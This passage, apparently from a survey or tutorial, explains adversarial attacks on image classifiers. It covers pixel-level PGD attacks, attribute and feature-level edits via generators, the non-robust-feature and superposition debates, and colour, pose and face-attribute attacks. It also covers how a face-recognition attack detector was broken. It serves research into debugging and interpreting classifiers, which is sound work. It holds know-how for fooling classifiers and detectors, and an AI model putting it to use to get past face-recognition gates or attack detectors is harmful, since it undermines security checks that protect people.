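# Finding human-readable weaknesses in neural classifiers with attribute-level and feature-level adversarial attacks

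## What attribute-level and feature-level attacks are

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of animal and object. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to the picture that makes the classifier's answer wrong. In attribute-level and feature-level attacks, a person can see the change and put it into words, such as a face looking older, a pen stroke leaning further, or a striped object appearing in the corner. These attacks are of interest partly for security, since someone could use such a change to get past a face-recognition gate, and partly for debugging. If a change that can be named keeps producing the same error, its name gives engineers a rough description of a weakness in the classifier that they can act on.

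### One small image

A computer stores a handwritten 0 on a grid 64 pixels wide and 64 high as a list of 4,096 brightness values, one per pixel. The classifier turns that list into ten numbers, one for each digit, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Each number is a class confidence, and the digit with the highest confidence is the answer. A confidence of 0.99 does not mean that such answers are right 99 times in 100. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A training procedure adjusts the network's internal settings until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples. Nobody writes rules for what a 0 looks like, so there are none to check for mistakes, and people have to search for the weaknesses from outside.

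An adversarial example is an input built to make the victim classifier, the trained model whose weaknesses someone is looking for, give a wrong answer. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, researchers had shown by 2004 that such inputs could defeat simple spam filters. The name dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues found adversarial examples for deep networks that classify images. In *Transcending Adversarial Perturbations*, Li, Jiang and Ma (2024) used adversarial images to attack MobileNet-V2, a compact network that labelled 99.33% of ordinary handwritten digits correctly.

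The attacks of 2013 were pixel-level attacks, which change pixel values directly, usually within a small size limit. On the image of the 0, such an attack would move each of the 4,096 brightness values slightly up or down. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a photograph of a robin, which VGG-19, an older image network, labelled correctly with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4 steps per pixel on a brightness scale of 255, VGG-19 labelled the photograph incorrectly, though the two versions look the same to a person. Such a change usually resembles noise when magnified, so it contains little that a person could name.

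An attribute-level attack changes a nameable property of the content, such as colour, pose or age. Li and colleagues changed the shape of the digit 0 by opening a gap at its lower left and gradually widening it. Past a certain width, MobileNet-V2 labelled the digit a 7. It also labelled a 1 as a 5 after a similar gradual change at the lower left corner, and in both cases a person can identify the change that accompanied the error.

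A feature-level attack adds or alters a perceptible pattern or object, whether or not anyone had named it beforehand. On the 0, that might be a short extra stroke beside the digit. This differs from an attribute-level attack mainly in that the stroke could be absent, whereas an attribute-level attack adjusts a property that every 0 has to some degree, such as slant or line width. Some cases fall in between. Eyeglasses on a face are an object, but many datasets list "wears glasses" as an attribute.

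Papers use these terms inconsistently. Li and colleagues use "structural" modifications, "semantic" attributes, "attribute-level" adversaries and "feature-level" transformations for edits that largely overlap. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) groups shape, texture and colour changes together as semantic, and reserves "structural" for shape. *StyleAT* (Shapira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which is about face recognition, counts printed eyeglasses, make-up, ageing and changes of pose all as semantic attacks. Guo and colleagues sort attacks by where the attacker intervenes, so their "latent-space" category does not indicate what the viewer sees. Because of these differences, it is safer to judge an attack by what changed in the picture than by the method's name.

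### Generators and latent codes

Making a thousand edits like widening a gap in a 0, in small, measured steps, is hard to do by hand, so most researchers use a generator. This is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. One common way to train a generator is to set it against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. Training adjusts the generator's settings to make the discriminator fail. After training, different codes give different realistic images, and a small change to the code gives a slightly different image.

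Li and colleagues represented each handwritten digit with 144 numbers instead of its 4,096 pixel values. Ten of the numbers specify which digit to draw, 132 are noise that accounts for other variation in handwriting, and the last two have no meaning assigned in advance. By changing only these two, the researchers generated a five-by-five grid of variants of the same 0 and marked the ones that MobileNet-V2 misclassified. People identified the change as a gap at the lower left only after looking along the grid.

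In a disentangled code, each number controls one property and leaves the others alone. Real generators approach this ideal to varying degrees. The degree matters because when one number changes both the gap and the thickness of the line, it is unclear which change affected the classifier. "Latents" also refers to the generator's internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while turning a code into an image, and some feature-level attacks alter those instead of the code.

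A small change in the code can produce a very large change in the pixels. On the digits, DeepFool, a pixel-level attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, moved images an average straight-line distance of 0.99 in pixel values. Li and colleagues' edits averaged 15.86. Under a rule that allows only small pixel changes, the widened 0 would hardly count as an adversarial example.

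### When an attack counts as a success

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped that rule. Write *f*(*x*) for the classifier's answer on an image *x*, and *o*(*x*) for the true label, the class that a competent person would give it. The older definition needs a source image *x′* that the classifier gets right. The attacked image *x* must lie within a small distance ε of *x′* and have the same true label, and the classifier's answer on it must be wrong:

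‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) = *o*(*x′*) = *o*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*).

The unrestricted definition keeps only the last condition, *f*(*x*) ≠ *o*(*x*), and applies it to any image that looks realistic to people. It doesn't limit the size of the change or require a source image. Song and colleagues give the example of a stop sign. An attacker under the older definition puts stickers on an existing sign, but under the unrestricted definition the attacker may also make a new sign with a different font and size, as long as people still see a stop sign.

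An attack that changes each pixel only slightly cannot change an image's true label, but a larger change can, so people have to check the result. For example, a 0 that has lost enough of its lower left side begins to look like a 7. Song and colleagues therefore showed each generated image to five paid workers, who could also mark it as belonging to no class, and took the majority vote. On ordinary handwritten digits, this procedure gave the right label 99.6% of the time.

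They then attacked two digit classifiers whose designers had proved that small pixel changes could succeed at most 35.0% of the time against one and 5.8% against the other. The classifiers gave every generated image a different label from the intended one, while the workers assigned 86.6% and 88.8% of the images to the intended class. Song and colleagues note that this does not break the proofs, which cover only small changes. For the digit 1, the workers chose the intended class for only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images, so around half of those images would have been wrongly counted as successes without the human check.

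Some researchers also require that people not notice the editing. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCOOTER* that the literature uses "unrestricted" imprecisely. Their formal definition requires that the edit go unnoticed, that people still give the image the same label, and that the model get it wrong. They tested six published attacks on 346 people, three that alter colours and three that use diffusion models (generators that build up an image by removing noise step by step), and none went unnoticed. This is a serious failing in an attack meant to get past a human moderator, but it hardly matters for debugging, because people can only describe changes they can see.

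The unrestricted definition is also too broad for debugging because it includes every ordinary mistake the classifier makes on an unaltered photograph. Researchers who adopt it usually add their own limit on what the attack may change, and that limit determines what kind of weakness they can find.

Four more terms can apply to any of the attacks above. A targeted attack is meant to produce one chosen wrong class, for instance to make the 0 come out as a 7. A universal attack is one change that works on many source images. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its internal settings, and can calculate which change would raise the model's confidence in the wrong class. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and typically can only submit images and read the answers. Engineers who examine their own classifier have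 white-box access.

### Eyespots and the mimic octopus

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, took inspiration from animals whose markings act as feature-level attacks. The ringlet butterfly, for example, startles predatory birds with eyespots on its wings, which are round marks with a dark centre and a light ring. The rest of the butterfly still looks like a butterfly. The eyespots work on different birds, against different backgrounds and from different angles, and anyone can describe them.

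For *Dynamic mimicry in an Indo-Malayan octopus* (2001), Norman, Finn and Tregenza filmed nine mimic octopuses off Sulawesi and Bali. When small damselfish attacked, an octopus would put six arms down a hole and stretch the other two, banded and undulating, in opposite directions, so that it resembled a banded sea snake, which eats damselfish. Casper and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a widely used network that sorts photographs into a thousand classes, labelled a photograph of the mimic octopus a sea snake, so the same feature appears to fool both a fish and a neural network.

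Casper and colleagues conclude from such cases that an attack must meet two requirements to teach people something about a classifier. A person must be able to describe it, and it must be robust, meaning that it works across many source images and viewing conditions. Robustness matters because the description is a general claim about the network, such as "bands make this network classify an image as a sea snake." An attack that works only on a single photograph from a single angle does not support such a claim, however easy it is to describe.

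A description can meet both requirements and still be wrong. Eyespots look like eyes to us, and the traditional explanation is that birds mistake them for a predator's eyes. Mizuno, Lagisz and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of eyespot anti-predator mechanisms*, pooled 33 studies of how birds respond to patterned prey, real and artificial. Eyespots raised avoidance by about 24% and other conspicuous patterns by about 17%, a difference well within chance. Larger marks worked better than smaller ones, but pairs worked no better than single marks, although they should have if the birds saw a face. The question remains open, because some individual experiments do favour eyes (great tits recoiled more from lifelike eyespots than from equally contrasting circles) and the pooled data cover only seven bird species. For now, the evidence better supports describing an eyespot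 as "a big, high-contrast mark" than as an eye, which is how most people would describe it from looking at the wing.

One photograph of the octopus likewise cannot show whether the ResNet-50's answer depends on the animal's patterning or its shape and posture. Casper and colleagues attribute the resemblance to patterning, not shape, while Norman and colleagues also describe a posture and warn that human interpretations of mimicry are subjective. *The banded colour patterns of sea snakes discourage attack by predatory fishes* (Goiran, Shine and Shine, 2022) describes an experiment that isolated the effect of bands. Flexible snake-shaped models, some black and some banded, were pulled through the water. Similar numbers of fish followed both kinds, but almost all the attacks were on the black ones, so the bands made the difference. A similar test of the classifier would keep the octopus's outline,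 paint out the bands and check whether the label changes.

### The four steps

Work that uses attacks to find weaknesses follows the same sequence, as a small example from Casper and colleagues shows. The victim classifier was again a ResNet-50, and the aim was to make it label bees as flies.

1. Choose what the attack may change. Casper and colleagues allowed a square patch covering one-sixteenth of the picture and left the rest of the photograph alone.
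2. Search. A computer adjusted the patch, by way of a generator, until photographs of bees that contained it came out as "fly".
3. Describe the result. The patches that came out of the search contained coloured circles.
4. Test the description. If coloured circles are what matters, then a real object with coloured circles on it ought to work too. Casper and colleagues put a picture of a traffic light into a photograph of a bee, and the classifier went from 55% confidence in "bee" to 97% confidence in "fly".

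After the third step, researchers have a wrong answer and a visible change, but they don't yet know whether the change caused the error. Shapira and colleagues found this problem with DiffPrivate, an earlier attack on face recognition that makes visible edits to a face. When they passed its images through JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove fine pixel detail but leave the visible edits in place, its success rate fell markedly. They concluded that DiffPrivate had also been adding imperceptible pixel noise, which was partly responsible for the attack's success.

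## Why people cannot read most pixel-level attacks

After a pixel-level attack, engineers know the classifier's wrong answer and exactly how the brightness of each pixel changed, but they usually cannot explain the mistake. This is partly because of how the attack searches for changes and partly because of what neural networks learn from photographs, which researchers have not settled.

### How the search works

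Take a colour photograph 224 pixels wide and 224 high. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue brightness, which makes 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. Call this list *x*, its correct label *y* and the attacker's change δ. The attacker looks for the change that does the most damage without moving any number by more than ε:

maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every input *i*.

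*L* is the loss, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. It is small when the classifier is confident in the correct label and grows as that confidence falls. Some attacks limit the straight-line distance between the two images instead of the change to each input.

Nobody can try every combination of 150,528 changes, so most attacks follow the slope of the loss. The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write one step of it as

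*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) ).

The gradient ∇*L* is a list of 150,528 slopes, one for each input brightness, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that brightness rose. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative. The attack then changes every brightness by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π brings any value that is now more than ε from its original back within that limit. The computer recalculates the slopes at the new image and repeats the step. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the chosen wrong class.

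Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used ten steps with α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255. On the usual 0 to 255 brightness scale, a value that starts at 120 and always has a negative slope goes to 118, 116, 114 and 112, then stays there because the projection cancels any further move. Nothing in the rule makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the changes need not form an edge, a stripe or any other shape a person could name.

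### Why invisible changes are enough

An early explanation, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, is that many tiny changes add up. Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and sums the results into a score. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. The attacker raises each input with a positive weight by 1/255 and lowers each input with a negative weight by the same amount. Every one of these changes moves the score in the same direction, so the total is

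150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds between two classes, a shift of 5.9 takes the classifier from 95% confidence in the right class to 5%. Each change is one step on the 255-step scale, which is too small to see. The attack shifts the score this far because its pattern of signs matches the weights. Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.015, because its positive and negative effects would nearly cancel.

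This arithmetic explains why a successful change can be invisible, but not why people cannot read it when they magnify it. The attack on a linear classifier is a picture of the signs of its weights, so if those weights formed a drawing of a robin, the attack would look like a robin too. We still need to explain why the things a classifier is sensitive to look like noise to us.

### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

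*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the apparent noise contains real information about the classes. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any pattern in the photographs that helps predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker can reverse these faint patterns with very small changes to the image.

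Their definitions assume two classes, with *y* equal to +1 or −1. A feature is a function *f* that turns an image into a number. It is useful if it agrees with the label on average, meaning that the mean of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust if the mean stays above zero even after the attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. A non-robust feature is useful but fails this second test.

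A small example shows why a classifier would rely on a measurement that a slight change can reverse. Suppose one measurement averages +1 in the first class and −1 in the second, with a standard deviation of 1, and another averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They are equally informative because the class averages are two standard deviations apart in both cases. If an attacker lowers either measurement by 0.25 for inputs in the first class, the larger one still indicates the correct class on average, at 0.75, but the smaller one now indicates the wrong class, at −0.15. The most accurate linear classifier nevertheless gives the smaller measurement ten times the weight of the larger one, to make up for its smaller scale.

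To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then chose a target class for each training image, attacked the image until the classifier gave it that class, and relabelled it with that class. A person would see, for example, a dog labelled "cat", with no visible trace of a cat. They trained a new classifier on these mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. If the perturbations were only quirks of the original classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful from them.

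They chose the target classes at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, such as labeling every dog "cat". The fixed rule is a stricter test, because a classifier that learned from the visible content would then mislabel ordinary dogs as cats. They repeated the experiment on a nine-class version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The table gives the accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

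| Training images | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, correctly labelled | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked, fixed-rule target labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the ImageNet set, so the new classifiers learned a good deal from changes that people cannot see. If this account is right, the noise on an attacked photograph reflects patterns that the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that no explanation of a model that relies on such patterns can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Attribute-level and feature-level attacks could therefore uncover only the part of the classifier's behaviour that people can put into words.

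### The replies in *Distill*

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, some with new experiments. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), tested whether faint traces of visible features had leaked into the perturbations. A linear model restricted to ten provably robust features, trained on the random-target images, reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that figure matches the ImageNet result. The corresponding CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak is proportionally larger than this comparison suggests. When trained on the fixed-rule images, however, the same model scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. Leakage therefore does not explain the 43.7% result, which is the better number to quote.

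Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar effect without an attack. Wallace trained a classifier briefly, had it label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and kept only the 18,768 that it labelled incorrectly. A new classifier trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In Wallace's interpretation, the wrong labels carry information about the classifier that produced them, so training on them partly copies that classifier. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the original researchers reply that the copy can do well on ordinary photographs only if the features it copies are useful there, which is what they had claimed.

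Nakkiran provides the strongest evidence that perturbations can be unreadable. Nakkiran modified PGD to push one classifier towards the target class while keeping ten others on the correct answer. The resulting attacks fooled the intended classifier 98.6% of the time but caused the same error in a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. A new classifier trained on the mislabelled attack images also learned almost nothing about the real classes, scoring 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% when the attacks came from ordinary PGD.

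Some pixel-level attacks exploit regularities in the data, and others exploit quirks of a single network. Engstrom and colleagues accept this and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. Someone looking at a magnified perturbation has no obvious way to tell which kind of attack produced it.

It is also unclear what a non-robust feature looks like. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh looked for them in linear models that separate trucks from frogs. The fine-grained patterns in the photographs were less robust and less useful than the coarse ones, and no single pattern was clearly both useful and fragile. Goh could build a useful, fragile feature by adding together many fragile patterns, each nearly useless alone. Such a sum resembles the linear example above and has no short description. Goh also found a gap in the formal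 definition, because a mix of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as useful and non-robust. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later disputed that non-robust features are really useful.

### Features that share dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause in how a network stores what it has learned. Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. A layer of 512 units has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. If the network represents more features than that, some directions must overlap, an arrangement called superposition.

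Overlap causes interference. Write **v**ⱼ for the direction of feature *j*, *a*ⱼ for its strength and **h** for the layer's activations. A later layer that measures feature *j* gets

**v**ⱼ · **h** = *a*ⱼ + Σ *a*ᵢ (**v**ⱼ · **v**ᵢ), summing over every other feature *i*.

On ordinary images most features are inactive, so the sum on the right stays small. An attacker can make it large by activating many features slightly. For example, if a hundred features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1, and the attacker activates each with strength 0.1, the total is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, the same as if feature *j* were fully present.

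This would also explain why people cannot read the perturbation. The hundred features may have nothing in common except that their directions overlap with that of feature *j*, so a perturbation containing a small amount of each would look like noise, even if a person could recognise every feature separately.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When they made each input zero more often, the networks packed in more features. The number of features per dimension, a measure of superposition, correlated almost perfectly with vulnerability to attack (*r* ≈ 0.99) when the attack targeted one output at a time. With a more conventional gradient attack, vulnerability also rose with superposition, but it dipped where the features had settled into opposite pairs. Changing how often inputs are zero changes the data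 as well as the superposition, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that superposition causes vulnerability. A second experiment adds support, because training the networks to resist attacks reduced both their vulnerability and their superposition without any change in how often inputs were zero.

The evidence from a real image classifier is less direct, because nobody can count the features in a ResNet-18 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50). Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct the classifier's activations from a few features. Its reconstructions were more accurate for classifiers trained to resist attacks, as one would expect if those classifiers had less superposition. In the last stage of the network, images attacked with PGD also activated 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge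 that these measurements are proxies for superposition and that they cannot say how much of the vulnerability superposition causes.

Stevinson and colleagues varied superposition in vision transformers, a newer type of image network. They inserted a bottleneck of a chosen width just before the final layer, which scores the ten CIFAR-10 classes. A two-dimensional bottleneck forced the class directions to overlap heavily, while a ten-dimensional one left room for all of them.

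If attacks exploit the overlap, the overlap should predict how they affect the scores of other classes. In one example, an attack that changed a classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". For each successful attack, the researchers compared the effect of the pixel changes on each class with the effect that the overlaps predicted, excluding the original and target classes because those would match trivially. The average correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and fell to 0.16 with ten.

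The fall in correlation supports the account but also shows its limits. The researchers calculated the correlation only over successful attacks, so attacks still worked on the ten-dimensional networks, where overlap between classes explained little. Interference in earlier layers might account for some of these successes, but the experiment measured interference only in the final layer. The two-dimensional networks were also poor classifiers, with 58.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs compared with 89.3% for the ten-dimensional ones. However, the effect can occur without an artificial bottleneck. When the researchers removed it and strengthened weight decay, a common training setting that keeps a network's weights small, the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable.

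This account is compatible with the one based on non-robust features. A faint regularity in the photographs can be useful for classification even if its direction in the network overlaps with many others. To explain the mislabelled-image experiment, Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful on ordinary photographs.

### A detector based on human attributes

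*Attacks Meet Interpretability* (Tao et al., 2018) makes the simpler assumption that some neurons in a face-recognition network respond to attributes people would name, such as the eyes or the nose, and that adversarial attacks bypass these neurons. If so, pixel-level attacks would be unreadable because they act on neurons that respond to features people have no words for.

*Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings* (2023) describes a detector built on this assumption. To find the neurons tied to an attribute, the researchers changed only that attribute in a face, then changed everything except that attribute, and selected the neurons that both tests identified. They then made a second version of the network in which these neurons had more influence and the others had less. The detector flagged an image as adversarial when the two versions disagreed about the face.

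Nicholas Carlini broke the detector in 2019. Because it checks only whether the two versions of the network agree, an adversarial image gets through if both give it the same wrong answer. Such an image has fooled even the version in which the attribute neurons had extra influence, so the attack is unlikely to work purely by bypassing them. Some attacks may still mostly use other neurons, but Carlini's result means that pixel-level attacks can't be assumed to bypass a readable set of neurons.

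### What people can read in pixel changes

The attacks described so far each alter a single photograph, so the perturbation depends on the incidental details of that photograph as well as on the classifier. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021) reasoned in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* that a perturbation that has to work on many images would contain more information about the classifier. They therefore computed universal attacks, each of which had to push 256 varied images from other classes towards one target class.

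At regular intervals they also refined the perturbation. They passed it through all of the classifier's layers except the last few, which choose the class. They then amplified fivefold the regions that produced strong activations in the last of these layers and erased the rest. On VGG-16, which is similar to VGG-19, this produced shapes that people can associate with the target class, such as nails for the class "nail". When they dropped the size limit altogether and ran an attack until it worked on every test image, features of the target class also appeared, repeated across the perturbation.

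Akhtar and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that image networks and people rely on fundamentally different things. The results show that an ordinarily trained classifier responds to some recognisable patterns and that gradients can reveal them. But the refinement step erases everything outside the strongest regions, so the clean final picture omits part of the original attack. The researchers also judged the shapes by eye and printed the class name beside each one, which makes a shape such as a nail much easier to find.

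Averaging perturbations over classifiers has a similar effect to averaging them over images. Menn and colleagues reported in 2023 that averaging the perturbations computed for many different models reveals features people can identify. A plausible reason is that patterns specific to each network cancel out, while shared patterns remain.

*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) asks whether even the unreadable part might be connected to things people recognise. A non-robust feature could respond to a dataset artefact unrelated to the object, or to a small piece of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which looks like noise on its own.

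To separate these possibilities, the researchers took classifiers trained only on mislabelled, attacked images, as in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, and tested them on rebuilt photographs in which only robust features predicted the class. A classifier that had learned only dataset artefacts should have done no better than guessing. With random target labels, the classifiers scored between 21% and 23% on several such CIFAR-10 test sets, where guessing gives 10%. Some of that could be the leakage that Goh had found, so the researchers repeated the test with fixed-rule labels, which should make any leaked visible features lower the score. The CIFAR-10 scores fell to between 11% and 14%, barely above chance, but scores on the nine-class ImageNet set stayed between 22% and 24%, about twice chance.

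So at least some non-robust features are linked to patterns that people recognise, with stronger evidence on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The experiment did not identify any of these patterns. The researchers gave the dog's nose as an example of what one might be, and a person looking at the perturbation still would not find it.

### Classifiers with legible gradients

Classifiers trained to resist pixel-level attacks produce the clearest pictures. Adversarial training attacks each batch of training images, usually with PGD, and trains the classifier to label the attacked images correctly. Tsipras and colleagues observed in 2019 that the gradients of such classifiers look more meaningful to people. These gradients tend to follow the outlines and parts of objects, while an ordinary classifier's gradient resembles static.

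The example of the two measurements shows why this might happen. The ordinary classifier gave the small, fragile measurement ten times the weight of the large one, so an attack that followed its gradient would mostly change something people can hardly see. Ilyas and colleagues proved, in a mathematical model of this kind, that adversarial training changes the classifier roughly as if every measurement had become noisier. We can crudely imitate this by adding 1 to both variances, which makes the weights 0.5 for the large measurement and about 0.1 for the small one. The gradient then points mostly along the larger difference between the classes, which a person would notice.

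An attack on an adversarially trained classifier can even produce a recognizable picture. Akhtar and colleagues, following earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues, started with blurred random images and attacked a robust ResNet until it assigned them to a chosen class. The results looked like objects of that class, with coherent shapes and backgrounds. The researchers note that doing the same with an ordinarily trained classifier would need more elaborate help from outside the classifier.

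This approach has three problems for debugging. The readable gradient belongs to the adversarially trained classifier, which may not have the same weaknesses as the one that engineers want to examine. Retraining also lowers accuracy. In experiments by Springer and colleagues, a standard ResNet-50 labelled 94.1% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and a robust one labelled 86.5% correctly. Finally, if an attack draws a convincing goose, then "goose" is the correct answer and the classifier has not made a mistake.

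"Unreadable" is a fair description of a small perturbation computed for one photograph and one ordinarily trained classifier, which is the usual case. Recognisable shapes do appear in gradients when researchers combine many images or many models, and they appear more clearly after adversarial training. However, those shapes mostly depict the target class, and engineers already expect a classifier to respond to nails when it predicts "nail". For debugging, they need to find features they did not expect to matter, such as the coloured circles that made a classifier label bees as flies, and the perturbations that people have managed to read rarely reveal such features.

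## Choosing what the attack may change

An attack that can only change the colours in a photograph cannot show that a classifier fails on overturned buses. When researchers list the permitted changes in advance, they can name each weakness the attack finds, but the attack cannot test changes they did not think of. A less restricted search can find unexpected weaknesses, which someone then has to interpret. The methods below are ordered roughly from most to least restricted.

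### Colour and pose

Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, let an attack change only two numbers. They described each pixel by its hue (its position on the colour wheel), its saturation (how colourful it is) and its value (the largest of its red, green and blue brightnesses). The attack shifts the hue of every pixel by the same amount δ_H and the saturation by the same amount δ_S:

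*H*\* = (*H* + δ_H) mod 1, *S*\* = clip(*S* + δ_S, 0, 1), *V*\* = *V*.

The "mod 1" makes hue wrap around the colour wheel, and "clip" keeps saturation between 0 and 1.

Hosseini and Poovendran's attack needs no gradient because it searches over only two numbers, the shifts in hue and saturation. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per image, starting with hue alone and gradually allowing larger changes in saturation, and stopped when the network misclassified the image. The attack reduced VGG16's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.6% to 5.7%. It reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy from 87.3% to 8.4%, so that network's resistance to small pixel changes hardly helped. When they trained a VGG16 on recoloured images as well, it kept 69.1% accuracy under the attack, though its accuracy on ordinary images was only 89.9%.

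The 5.7% is a worst case over many attempts. The first random hue fooled VGG16 on just over 14% of images, which is closer to the effect of a single arbitrary recolouring. Shifting the hue can also alter the pattern of light and dark, so "colour" is a slightly too narrow name for the change. For example, a pure yellow and a pure blue both have a value of 1, but the yellow looks much brighter. Recolouring preserves the true label only if colour does not define the class, which is the case for trucks but not for lemons, since a green lemon looks like a lime.

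Pose is harder to change, because nobody can turn a photographed bus around to see its other side. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used a renderer, a program that draws a picture of a three-dimensional model. Their search controlled six numbers **w**, three for rotation and three for position, and looked for

**w**\* = argmax *f*ₜ(*R*(**w**)),

where *R* draws the object in that pose and *f*ₜ is the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong class *t*. Their main renderer could not supply gradients. They estimated each slope by nudging one parameter up and down and comparing the losses, which is practical for a handful of parameters but not for 150,528 pixel brightnesses.

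The classifier under attack was Inception-v3, trained on ImageNet, and the objects were 30 models of things found in traffic, such as school buses and traffic lights. Inception-v3 labelled 83.23% of ordinary views correctly, but in random poses it was right only 3.09% of the time for the median object. Some of those poses put the object far from the camera, where a person might also fail to recognize it. Small rotations are better evidence of a weakness because they rarely hide what an object is. Starting from poses that Inception-v3 labelled correctly, the smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8° and 10°, depending on the axis.

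Alcorn and colleagues also report that 99.9% of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 fooled AlexNet, an older network. However, AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of these objects anyway, so this is very weak evidence of shared weaknesses. Training AlexNet on the bad poses cut its error rate on the 30 objects to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven objects kept out of training was still 89.2%. "Unusual poses" correctly described the weakness, but training on examples of it fixed the problem mainly for the objects in those examples.

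### Attributes from a list

For faces, researchers can start from existing lists of attributes. CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs, records 40 yes/no attributes for each picture, such as "smiling" or "wavy hair". *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2019) uses generators that edit a photograph according to a short list of attribute strengths. The attack passes the edited face to the classifier, traces the gradient back through the generator, and adjusts only the attribute strengths until the label changes. In one case, it gradually added eyeglasses to a woman's face until a gender classifier labelled her a man.

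Joshi and colleagues attacked a binary classifier they had trained on CelebA. They changed single attributes (eyeglasses, age and skin complexion) and several at once, and found that attacks worked better when they could adjust more attributes. However, changing more attributes makes the weakness harder to name, because attributes cannot be perfectly separated. The researchers note that this also makes it hard to train one generator to handle many attributes, so they chained together generators that each handled one.

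There are too many combinations of attributes to test them all. Forty yes/no attributes give 780 pairs, 9,880 triples, and about 1.1 trillion combinations of all sizes, and each attribute can also vary in strength. Researchers use gradient-based optimisation because a single gradient calculation shows how a small change in each of the forty strengths would affect the classifier's output.

Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *SemanticAdv*, attacked face verification, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. The aim was to get an edited photograph of one person accepted as another. They began with a generator that can change one attribute, for example black hair to blonde. The obvious way to make the edit gradual is to mix the old attribute list **c** with the new one:

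*x*\* = *G*(*x*, α**c** + (1 − α)**c**_new), with α between 0 and 1.

This leaves the attacker a single number, α. Qiu and colleagues instead mixed the generator's internal activations. The first half of the generator, *G*_enc, turns the photograph and attributes into a feature map, a stack of grids of activations, and the second half, *G*_dec, turns the feature map into a picture. They computed one feature map for each hair colour and blended the two:

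*x*\* = *G*_dec( **β** ⊙ *G*_enc(*x*, **c**) + (1 − **β**) ⊙ *G*_enc(*x*, **c**_new) ).

Here **β** contains one mixing weight for each entry of the feature map, and ⊙ is elementwise multiplication. A penalty on differences between neighbouring weights keeps the blend smooth.

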